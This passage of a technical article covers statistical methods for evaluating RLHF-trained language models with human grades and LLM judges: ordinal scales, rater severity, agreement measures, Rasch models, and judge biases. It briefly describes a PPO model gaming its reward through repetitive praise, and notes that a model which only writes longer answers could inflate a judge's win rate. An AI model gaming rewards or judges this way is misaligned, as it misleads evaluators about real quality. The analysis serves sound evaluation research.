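The error may affect the main result for this task, in which the models had to continue a review as positively as possible. Adding PPO raised the mean grade for positive sentiment by 0.21 points, again with a p value of 0.001. But in comparisons among the other models, a difference of 0.177 has a p value of 0.404, and a difference of 0.333 has a p value of 0.0027. Judging by those comparisons, the gain from PPO is probably not significant, while NLPO's gain of 0.30 probably is.

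The same data show how merging the axes into one score can mislead. Without the KL penalty, PPO learned to write repetitive praise, such as a sample that repeats "I highly recommend these movies!" The model scored 4.36 for sentiment and 3.16 for coherence, compared with 3.01 and 4.13 for the human-written continuations. The average of the two axes is 3.76 for the model and 3.57 for the humans, so an evaluator who reported only the average would rank the repetitive praise above human writing.

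### Order and distance

The numbers on an ordinal scale only give an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between the numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Grades from 1 to 7 are ordinal, but taking their mean treats them as an interval scale.

Suppose the supervised baseline gets a 5 on every prompt, while the PPO model gets a 3 on half of the prompts and a 7 on the other half. Both have a mean of 5. If we count each 7 as an 8 because excellent answers deserve more credit than the scale gives them, the PPO model's mean rises to 5.5 and it beats the baseline. If we instead count each 3 as a 2 because poor answers deserve a larger penalty, its mean falls to 4.5 and it loses. Both changes keep all the answers in the same order, so we can't determine which model is better from the grades alone.

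The anchors in the summarization study give some reason to doubt that the steps on the scale are equal. On accuracy, one trivial detail that the post doesn't support lowers a summary from 7 to 5. On coverage, leaving out one important fact can lower it from 7 to 4, while leaving out everything relevant lowers it only three more points, to 1.

To see when the spacing matters, let $v_k$ be the true value of grade $k$ and $P(Y \ge k)$ the share of a model's answers with at least that grade. The PPO model's lead in average value is

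$$\sum_{k=2}^{7} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,\big[P_{\text{PPO}}(Y \ge k) - P_{\text{SFT}}(Y \ge k)\big].$$

Each step of the scale adds to the gap between the two models' mean scores by its size times the difference in the share of answers that reach it. If the PPO model's share is at least as large at every step, its mean cannot be lower, however the grades are spaced. In the example, a smaller share of its answers reach grades 4 and 5 but a larger share reach grades 6 and 7, so the spacing decides which model has the higher mean. Readers can check which case applies if a study publishes how often each model got each grade, but not from the two means alone.

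The share of 7s doesn't depend on how the grades are spaced, because it uses only one cutoff on the scale. But the result then depends on which cutoff the evaluator picks. In the example, the PPO model leads 50% to 0% on 7s but trails 50% to 100% on grades of 5 or more. A similar reversal could in principle occur in the summarization study, where the shares of 7s were 45% and 20%, although the PPO model's lead on every axis makes this less likely.

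### Modelling the grades as ordinal

Ordinal regression estimates the spacing from the data. In the ordered probit model, a rater perceives quality on a continuous scale, and six thresholds $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_6$ divide this scale into seven grades. If the perceived quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, the probability of grade $k$ is

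$$P(Y = k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \mu) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - \mu),$$

with $\tau_0 = -\infty$ and $\tau_7 = \infty$. Fitting the model yields the thresholds and the difference in $\mu$ between the two language models. It can also include adjustments for individual raters and prompts, since some raters are stricter and some prompts harder. The ordered logit model uses $\sigma$ in place of $\Phi$. There, a better language model multiplies the odds of reaching each grade by the same factor. The odds of a 7 in the summarization study were 45 to 55 for the PPO model and 20 to 80 for the baseline, a factor of 3.3, so the odds of getting at least a 6, or at least a 5, should also differ by a factor of 3.3.

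The share of 7s is enough for a rough probit estimate. The supervised baseline gets a 7 on 20% of its summaries, which puts its mean 0.84 standard deviations below the threshold for a 7. The PPO model gets a 7 on 45%, which puts its mean 0.13 below the threshold, so it leads the baseline by about 0.7 standard deviations. By the same calculation, it leads the posters' own summaries by 0.61. If the errors in the two grades are independent, it should beat those summaries in $\Phi(0.61/\sqrt{2})$, or 67%, of direct comparisons. The actual win rate was about 70% before the correction for length, so the grades and the comparisons are closely consistent in this case.

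In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) used simulations to test how much it matters in practice whether grades are analysed as interval or ordinal data. They fitted ordered probit models to existing human grades of machine-written text, mostly on six-point scales, and used the fitted values to generate artificial experiments in which one of two systems was better by a known amount. The experiments had 50, 100 or 500 texts per system, with 3 or 10 grades per text and low, average or high variation between raters and texts. The true difference ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. For each combination, they ran 100 experiments and counted how often each analysis found a significant difference.

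The ordinal analysis detected the difference more often in every case, and its advantage was greatest for small differences and noisy grades. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the interval analysis with 100. Small differences are common. Of 12 differences that Howcroft and Rieser estimated from real data, 9 were less than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size with 100 texts and three grades per text requires the ordinal analysis, unless the variation is low.

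These results favour the ordinal analysis partly because an ordinal model generated the data. The true differences were also all above zero, so the simulation does not show how often each analysis would wrongly report a difference between equally good systems. This could matter because the two analyses calculated p values by different methods. If the ordinal method tends to give smaller p values, it would detect more real differences but also produce more false positives.

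Howcroft and Rieser also recommend reducing noise before analysis. In one of their datasets, new raters were given more detailed instructions for grading the texts from an earlier study, and they agreed with one another more than the earlier raters had.

### The case for averaging

The dispute over treating ordinal grades as interval data goes back at least to the early 1970s, and there are good arguments for averaging. With enough independent grades, the mean is approximately normal even if the individual grades are not, and no single grade can dominate it because all grades lie between 1 and 7. The usual tests for a difference between mean grades are therefore sound, but whether a higher mean reflects better answers depends on the rubric and the raters.

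Uneven spacing between grades also does less harm than the example with 3s and 7s suggests. The mean can pick the wrong winner only if the better model reaches some grades more often than its rival and others less often, and the steps are uneven in the right places. Suppose a baseline gets a 5 on half of the prompts and a 6 on the other half, while the PPO model gets a 5 on 30%, a 6 on 50% and a 7 on 20%. The PPO model leads by 5.9 to 5.5. If the step from 6 to 7 is worth twice as much as the others, the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.6 points, but the PPO model still wins. Averaging is therefore safer for deciding which model is better than for deciding by how much, which is a problem for anyone who wants to turn mean grades into percentages.

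The standard ordered probit model assumes that answer quality varies by the same amount for both language models. This is badly wrong for the example with 3s and 7s, where the baseline's grades don't vary at all. A more flexible version can give each language model its own spread, but one with a higher mean and a wider spread may produce both more excellent answers and more terrible ones. The evaluator then has to decide how to weigh the excellent answers against the terrible ones, which is the same problem that the spacing of the grades raised.

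Results from ordinal models are also harder to read. Most readers understand a rise in the mean grade from 5 to 5.5 more easily than a lead of 0.7 standard deviations on an unobserved scale. Evaluators can report the mean for readability, publish the full distribution of grades and use an ordinal model to check whether the conclusion holds.

### Grades against preferences

A model that wins most comparisons can still have the lower mean grade, but this can also depend on how the grades are spaced. If the supervised baseline always gets a 4, while the PPO model gets a 5 on 60% of prompts and a 1 on the other 40%, the PPO model wins 60% of comparisons but has a mean of 3.4. The PPO model would have the higher mean if the step from 4 to 5 were worth more than two thirds of the distance from 1 to 4.

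Grades can also hide a difference that a comparison would show. A rater may find one answer slightly better than another and still give both a 5.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), human raters and an LLM judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, graded single answers from 1 to 7. In a separate task, they compared the same answers in pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the grades into preferences by letting the higher grade win. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons for about 60% of pairs, both for people and for the LLM judge.

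Most of these differences involve a tie. Of the 500 pairs in the human data, 45% had a winner in one task and a tie in the other, while only 14% had opposite winners. Grading produced more ties than direct comparison, 41% against 31%. Where both tasks had a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

Much of the disagreement between grades and direct comparisons may not come from the format. In another check by Bansal and colleagues, one person's direct comparisons agreed with the majority view of three other people 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the grades and the comparisons agreed 63% of the time. Switching from grades to comparisons therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking another person to make the same comparison, although the two figures come from different sets of judgements.

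The study's explanations for the inconsistency also conflict. Its abstract reports that people gave higher grades to denser answers but preferred accuracy in comparisons. In an example from the main text, raters preferred the denser answer in the comparison, but its density lowered its grade.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format also changes the result of an evaluation. They trained one reward model on grades and another on comparisons, both produced by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Instead of PPO, they used best-of-64, a simpler method in which the supervised model Alpaca-7B writes 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. Human raters judged the selected answers to 553 new instructions, with answers from OpenAI's DaVinci-003 as the common opponent. The table gives the gain in win rate over Alpaca-7B without selection.

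| Reward model's training data | Gain measured by direct comparisons | Gain measured by grades |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

In direct comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons has a clear advantage. With grades, it falls 0.7 points behind, but that gap is well within the sampling error for 553 instructions, so the grades show no clear advantage either way. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rater.

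The reward model trained on comparisons raised the supervised model's win rate by 11.2 points when answers were compared and by 4.3 when they were graded, with the same prompts and opponent. A more likely reason than extra ties is that each reward model learned to favour the qualities that stand out in its own format. Extra ties could explain part of the difference, since counting each tie as half a win pulls win rates towards 50%, but the gain from the reward model trained on grades hardly changed between formats. Reward models for PPO are usually trained on comparisons too, so a win rate may show a larger gain than grades of the same answers would.

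## How raters use the scale: severity, range, drift and agreement

Two raters can apply the same anchors to the same answer and still grade it differently. Some of these differences cancel out when both raters grade both models, but others shrink, enlarge or reverse the measured gain.

### Severity and range

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower grades than others to the same answers. Suppose a lenient rater gives the supervised baseline's answer a 5 and the PPO model's a 6, while a severe rater gives the same answers a 3 and a 4. Both raters record a gain of one point. Severity therefore cancels out of the difference between two models, as long as each rater grades both models equally often. It does affect the percentage gain over the baseline, which is 20% for the lenient rater and 33% for the severe one.

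Even trained professionals differ in severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation, raters marked errors in translated passages. Each rater had about the same number of passages from every translation system, so their average scores should have been similar. These averages were within 20% of the mean for English to German and within 30% for Chinese to English. The raters also differed in the kinds of errors they marked. One marked fewer accuracy errors but often marked awkward style, a category that another rater barely used.

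Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Some give every grade from 1 to 7, while others stay between 3 and 5. Raters who use a wider range have more influence on the difference between mean scores. If one such rater gives the baseline a 2 and the PPO model a 6, and two raters with a narrower range each give the baseline a 5 and the PPO model a 4, the PPO model leads by 0.67 points on average, although two of the three raters preferred the baseline.

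Stiennon and colleagues allowed for such differences in their nine-point confidence scale. For each rater, they calculated the confidence level above which the rater's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. They used only comparisons above this level to choose between reward models. Training worked better when they also included the less confident comparisons, so these still contained some information.

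### How a ceiling hides a gain

Grades can also crowd at the top of the scale. Suppose the baseline's answers to four prompts would deserve a 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale with no upper limit, and the PPO model's answers would each deserve one point more. If the scale ends at 7, raters have to give a 7 to every answer that deserves more.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
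| Baseline, deserved | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
| PPO model, deserved | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Baseline, given | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.25 |
| PPO model, given | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.75 |

The measured gain is half a point instead of a full point. A rater who compared the answers directly would prefer the PPO model's every time, but the grades produce two wins and two ties. Harder prompts, on which the baseline's answers deserved a 3, 4, 5 and 6, would show the full gain because none of the PPO model's answers would deserve more than a 7.

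In the summarization study, all the models got high grades for coherence, which left little room for PPO to improve them. Safety grades were also crowded near the maximum in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025). Three experts with psychiatric training used a 1-to-5 scale to grade nine language models' replies in 1,000 mental health conversations. The three best models averaged 4.51, 4.41 and 4.30 for guidance but 4.96, 4.95 and 4.95 for safety. They may be equally safe, but if one were safer, grades this close to the maximum could not show it.

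### Drift

A rater's standards can change over time. If raters grade the baseline in March and the PPO model in June, and become 0.3 points more lenient in between, the PPO model will score 0.3 points higher even if its answers are no better. Evaluators can prevent this by having raters grade both models' answers in the same sessions and in random order.

Stiennon and colleagues worried that their raters' criteria might shift as the raters gained experience and new ones joined. To check, they included comparisons between the supervised baseline's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred one to the other. A change in this rate would have suggested that the criteria had shifted, but it stayed relatively constant, within noise.

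With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so this check could easily miss a shift of less than 5 points. The researchers also retrained the supervised baseline several times during the project, so a change in the rate could have come from the model instead of the raters. Some kinds of drift might not affect the rate at all. If raters gradually became more tolerant of long summaries, this would mostly help the PPO models, which wrote longer ones, and might barely change comparisons between the baseline and the references.

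### How often raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of comparisons in which two raters pick the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 ± 1.5% for the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3 ± 1.3% for held-out raters, who produced none of it. In the main evaluation of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study, raters agreed with one another 73 ± 2% of the time and with the researchers 73 ± 3% of the time. The two papers' margins are not directly comparable, because the InstructGPT margins are 95% confidence intervals and the summarization margins are one standard error. A standard error of 2% corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±4%.

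The held-out raters agreed with each other more often than the training raters did, even though only the training raters had taken a screening test. High agreement doesn't show that raters are good at the task, because raters who always pick the longer answer would agree perfectly.

Agreement also depends on how similar the answers are. In the summarization study, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline, raters agreed with one another 70.8 ± 2.6% of the time. When both came from the PPO model of the same size, they agreed only 60.4 ± 5.9% of the time, less than two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The raters may have been just as careful in both cases but seen less difference between the PPO model's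 summaries.

Agreement rates also depend on the procedure. When Stiennon and colleagues compared raters with researchers, they left out comparisons in which either side was indifferent, which probably raised the agreement rate. They also hired only raters who agreed with them often enough in training, and later dismissed the weakest performers. The researchers agreed with each other in 65% to 80% of comparisons when they judged separately, but in about 95% after discussing them. Judgements made after a discussion are not independent, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how an outside reader would judge.

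### One judgement and many

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in different ways. Suppose most people would prefer one answer in every pair, and each rater independently picks this answer with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 73% when $p$ is about 0.84. A single judgement would therefore go against the majority about one time in six. But raters would also agree 73% of the time if they all picked the same answer in 46% of pairs and tossed a coin in the rest. In that case, more than half of the pairs would have no majority view to find.

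Extra raters help only if there is a majority view. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single raters. If disagreement comes from individual error, and researchers and raters are equally accurate, agreement should rise from 72% to 78%, whereas it should not rise at all if there is no majority view. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be individual error that averaging can reduce, although the result comes from the subset of comparisons that enough raters had judged.

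Averaging over many prompts makes a win rate precise even when single judgements are unreliable. If the majority would prefer the PPO model's answer on 80% of prompts, and each judgement matches the majority 84% of the time, the measured win rate is about 70%. With 1,000 prompts and one judgement for each, its standard error is about 1.4 points. Random errors pull the win rate towards 50% but don't change which model leads, and adding prompts doesn't bring it back to 80%. If the apparent errors are really differences in taste, though, 70% is a correct estimate of how often a randomly chosen person prefers the PPO model's answer.

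A shared bias does not average out. If every rater overvalues confident language, a million judgements will overvalue it as much as ten do.

### Correcting for chance

Raters who crowd their grades into one part of the scale often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that also works for more than two raters and for incomplete data, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

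Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between grades that different raters gave to the same answer, and $D_e$ is the expected disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the whole set. For unordered categories, disagreement can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, while for ordered grades it increases with the distance between them. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

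If two raters each give nine of ten answers a 7 and the other a 6, but choose different answers for the 6, they agree on 80% of the answers. Of the 20 grades, 18 are 7s, so two grades drawn at random would differ 19% of the time. The raters differ on 20% of the answers, so alpha is about −0.06. Despite the 80% agreement, they agree on which answers are better no more than chance would produce. When each answer in a comparison wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 73% gives an alpha of about 0.46.

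### Consistency and absolute agreement

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much of the variation in grades comes from the answers. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance due to differences between answers, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance due to differences in severity between raters, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance. The ICC has two common forms:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

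If one rater scores three answers 1, 3 and 5, and another scores the same answers 3, 5 and 7, their consistency is a perfect 1. Their absolute agreement is only 0.67, because the second rater is two points more lenient.

Badawi and colleagues calculated both consistency and absolute agreement between LLM judges and human experts. For GPT-4o's grades of empathy, consistency was 0.835 and absolute agreement was 0.288. GPT-4o ranked the models much as the experts did, but its average grade was 4.78, compared with their 3.96. Consistency is usually enough to decide which of two models is better, provided the same judge grades both. Absolute agreement is needed when an answer has to reach a fixed grade, or when people grade one model and GPT-4o grades the other.

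Even the consistency figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89, because the calculation included only nine models. The calculation also used each model's average over the 1,000 conversations, which removes most of the noise in single grades, so GPT-4o may be much less consistent with the experts on any one reply.

Crowding also lowers the ICC. The four LLM judges had consistency values from 0.26 to 0.69 for safety, and Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges may lack the necessary expertise. But the average squared difference between the judges' grades and the experts' was smaller for safety than for any other attribute. The experts' average safety grades for the nine models were all within half a point of each other, so $\sigma_a^2$ is small and even minor errors by the judges can produce a low ICC.

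The ICC also predicts how much extra raters help. If a single rater's grades have a consistency of $\rho$, the average of $m$ raters has a consistency of

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, four raters give 0.8. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

### Standardizing each rater's grades

A simple correction for severity and range is to convert each grade into a z-score,

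$$z = \frac{y - \bar{y}_r}{s_r},$$

where $y$ is the grade, and $\bar{y}_r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the grades from that rater. Every rater then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *ELQA* (2022), a study of questions and answers about English, used z-scores because some raters may be more generous than others even if they rank the answers the same way. Its raters saw five answers to each question, one from each of the sources that the study compared. That design suits the method, because no rater had more answers from a good source than the others had.

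*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) uses scores that measure translation errors, so harsh raters give higher scores and can dominate the average. One correction it examines multiplies each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters have the same mean. Z-scores also equalise the spread of each rater's scores.

Both corrections assume that every rater saw answers of similar quality. If one rater grades only the PPO model's answers and another only the baseline's, z-scores give both models an average of 0 and erase any gain.

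Even when the two models are balanced, other models in the evaluation can distort the result. Suppose one rater grades only the baseline and the PPO model, giving them a 5 and a 4. Two other raters give them a 4 and a 5, but also give a third model a 1. The PPO model leads by a third of a point on average before standardization. The first rater's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the baseline's one-point lead becomes 2 standard deviations. The third model raises the other raters' standard deviation to 1.7, so the PPO model's one-point lead becomes only 0.59. After standardization, the baseline leads by 0.27 standard deviations on average, although two of the three raters preferred the PPO model.

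Very good or very bad systems can change how the other systems in an evaluation rank. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) found this in simulations based on real data from WMT, an annual conference that ranks machine translation systems by human grades. The paper also examined whether the ranking depends on how hard the documents are to translate, since easy documents could make a system or a rater look better.

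Standardization can also amplify noise. A rater who gives nearly every answer a 4, with an occasional careless 5, has as much spread after standardization as a rater who uses the scale carefully. Standardization can't fix a ceiling effect, because answers that all got a 7 from the same rater remain tied. A percentage improvement in z-scores has no meaning, as with reward model scores.

Researchers can study severity directly by having several raters grade the same answers. The organisers of WMT collected such calibration data in 2022, with grades from 0 to 100. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* used the data to study how raters apply the scale, and found that small features of the grading interface can influence their behaviour. Some apparent rater habits may therefore come from the interface.

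### A separate term for each rater

A mixed-effects model estimates severity and the difference between the models together. In a simple version, the grade that rater $r$ gives to an answer to prompt $x$ is

$$y = \mu + \Delta\, m + u_x + v_r + \varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is 1 for the PPO model and 0 for the baseline, so that $\Delta$ is the gain. The term $u_x$ allows for easy and hard prompts, $v_r$ for lenient and severe raters, and $\varepsilon$ for random error. Unlike standardization, this model can correct for a severe rater who graded more of the PPO model's answers, provided that enough raters graded both models.

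The model treats the $v_r$ as random draws from a normal distribution, so it makes smaller corrections for raters with few grades. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for severity and 1 for random error, a rater who has given four grades and appears to be one point too lenient gets a correction of half a point. With 36 grades, the correction would be 0.9 points.

A constant correction for each rater can't account for raters who use a narrow range of the scale or prefer one model's style. Evaluators can allow for such a preference by adding a term $w_r m$, which lets the gain differ between raters. This often makes the estimated gain less certain. If the raters' gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an evaluation with four raters has a standard error of at least 0.25 points however many prompts they grade, and lowering that minimum requires more raters.

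Raters may also weigh the same qualities differently. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference where reviewers grade a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and also give an overall score. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three grades into an overall score, and where individual reviewers depart from this. In their simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of decisions on papers would have been different without these departures. A reviewer who cares mostly about presentation is severe towards some papers and lenient towards others, so a single severity term would not capture the difference in weighting.

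### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model to separate the severity of examiners from the quality of the work. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a rater gives grade $k$. The model is

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta$ the difficulty of the item, $\lambda$ the severity of the rater and $\tau_k$ the threshold for moving from grade $k-1$ to grade $k$. An item is one of the questions that the rater answers about the text, such as how accurate it is. All four quantities are in logits, the units of log odds. With only two grades, the formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the rater's standard in place of the opponent.

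For example, if an answer has $\theta = 1.5$, the item has $\delta = 0$, the rater has $\lambda = 0.5$ and the threshold between grades 5 and 6 is 0.3, the log odds of a 6 over a 5 are $1.5 - 0 - 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The rater is therefore about twice as likely to give a 6 as a 5. For a rater who is one logit more severe, the log odds are −0.3, and a 5 is more likely. An answer that is one logit better would bring the severe rater's odds back to about 2 to 1, because quality and severity are in the same unit.

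*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model to grades of summaries, separately for people and for LLM judges, with dimensions of quality as the items. To check the fit, it compares the predicted grades with the actual ones, tests whether the model can distinguish the summaries despite measurement error, and verifies that both groups used all five grades. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) converts the results of a Rasch analysis of language learners' essays back into ordinary grades by calculating a "fair average", the grade expected from a rater of average severity.

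The thresholds show whether raters use the grades as intended. Normally each threshold is higher than the one before. Suppose instead that the threshold for a 6 is 1 and the threshold for a 7 is 0. An answer whose quality is 0.5 after subtracting difficulty and severity is then equally likely to get a 5 or a 7, and less likely to get a 6. No level of quality makes a 6 the most likely grade. The accuracy scale of the summarization study, which left no obvious use for a 6, could have this problem.

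The Rasch model requires raters to grade some of the same answers. If every rater grades different answers, a low average could mean severe grading or bad answers. Stiennon and colleagues took 10–20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool, and an evaluation with grades could use a shared pool of answers in the same way.

The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and each rater's severity stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that severity may depend on who or what is being rated, change during the work, or be influenced by the previous items. More flexible models can drop some of these assumptions, but they need more data because they estimate more quantities. No version can detect severity that all raters share, because each version measures raters only against one another.

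### Nine language models on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used Rasch models to compare language models with people as raters of hate speech. The language models used the rating scale in unusual ways, and LLM judges could do the same when rating answer quality, which the study did not examine. The raters answered ten questions about each social media comment, such as whether it insults a group or calls for violence. Most questions had five possible answers. Higher grades meant more hateful, so a severe rater was one who was reluctant to call a comment hateful.

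To measure severity, the researchers used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings, and fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from those human ratings. All nine language models were less severe than the median person, ranging from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This gap of 1.09 logits means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

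These averages hide differences between the questions. The language models were especially likely to label comments as hate speech but generally less likely than expected to label them as dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and language models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of language models considered it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models take the more extreme questions more literally. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly more severe, and reduced GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by almost half.

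The researchers then fitted a model to ratings of 5,990 comments to test how the language models that gave them used the scale. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in no consistent order. Yet Krippendorff's alpha for the question about violence was 0.758, which indicates high agreement, although the researchers calculated it from the set of 70 comments. Alpha can be high even when raters use a scale badly, for example if they all jump from "disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same point and the steps in between mean little. The question about genocide had a lower alpha, 0.547, and the creators of the dataset had already reduced it to two answers because the human thresholds also did not work as intended.

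The language models still ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Disordered thresholds are therefore a bigger problem for measuring how far apart two texts are than for deciding which ranks higher. Merging neighbouring grades can restore the order of the thresholds, but it leaves raters with fewer steps for recording a small improvement.

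## Language models as judges: their errors and how to correct for them

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many evaluations of open-ended answers use an LLM judge. Some of a judge's errors only make the difference between two models harder to detect, while others can make the worse model appear better.

### How a judge compares two models

For each prompt in the evaluation set, a program fills a template with the prompt, the baseline's answer, the PPO model's answer and instructions on what makes an answer good. The judge picks the first answer, the second or, if the template allows it, a tie. The win rate is the average of these verdicts. In AlpacaEval, which Wang and colleagues used for RLSR, the judge gives a probability instead, so a 55% preference for one answer counts as 0.55 of a win. To obtain grades, evaluators show the judge one answer at a time with a rubric and compare the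 two models' average grades.

A judge's prompt template can affect its verdict as much as the answers do. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) told LLM judges what kind of user had asked for a piece of code. On the same standard programming problems, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B when the judges were told the user was a beginner, and 91% when they were told the user was an advanced developer. A judge's win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the template.

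### Preference for a position

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts differed for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama3-8B.

Judges differ in which position they favour. On a dataset of news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5's choice depended on the order of the summaries in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker lean towards the second position. Gemini-3-pro favoured the first position when it compared videos in *MEDit-Bench* (2026). It preferred human editors' videos to AI-edited ones 55.6% of the time when the human editors' videos came first and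 20.2% when they came second.

Suppose a judge always picks the second answer on 25% of prompts, regardless of content, and prefers the PPO model's answer on 60% of the rest. The PPO model's win rate is 70% if its answer always comes second and 45% if it always comes first. Judging every pair in both orders gives 57.5%, because each order-dependent prompt gives one win to each model. This removes the advantage of position but pulls the result towards 50%. Randomizing the order gives the same result on average, with more noise.

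Some evaluators do more than swap the answers once. In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) ran the judge three times in each order. Itzhak and colleagues used the judge's stated confidence to settle contradictory verdicts, but such verdicts may contain little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on answer pairs with a known correct choice. The judges' verdicts in the original order were right for 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the verdict, but for only 47–51% of the pairs where it did. Counting contradictory verdicts as ties therefore loses very little information.

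### Preference for length and for the judge's own style

Swapping the order of two answers does not correct for a judge's preference for long ones, because their lengths stay the same. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this preference by comparing a preview version of GPT-4 with itself and changing only the instructions to one copy. That copy's win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. A PPO model that had learned only to write more could raise its win rate in the same way.

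A judge may also favour answers in its own style. Dubois and colleagues had three language models judge the same four systems, two of which also served as judges. Each row of the table gives the systems' win rates against the GPT-4 preview model according to one judge.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
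| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored its own answers 12.8 points higher than the GPT-4 preview model did. But it also scored the other three systems about 7 points higher on average, which leaves roughly 6 points that could be self-preference. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus gives 8.5 points. These are rough estimates from a few older models. All three judges ranked the systems in the same order, and neither Claude 3 Opus nor Mistral Large preferred its own answers to those of the GPT-4 preview model.

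A PPO model and its baseline are usually trained from the same pretrained model, so a judge's self-preference may affect both alike. It becomes a problem when only one of them has learned from the judge, for example because the judge also supplied the reward during training.

### Consistency, agreement and ranking

Evaluators may call a judge reliable because it gives the same verdict when it judges the same answers again, because it agrees with people about individual answers, or because it ranks models as people do. A judge can have one of these properties without the others.

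In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested the first two with judges small enough to run on a local computer. A small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people graded all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge graded every answer three times using a rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same grade in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
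| Correlation with the average human grade (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Average distance from the human grade | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average grade compared with people's | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

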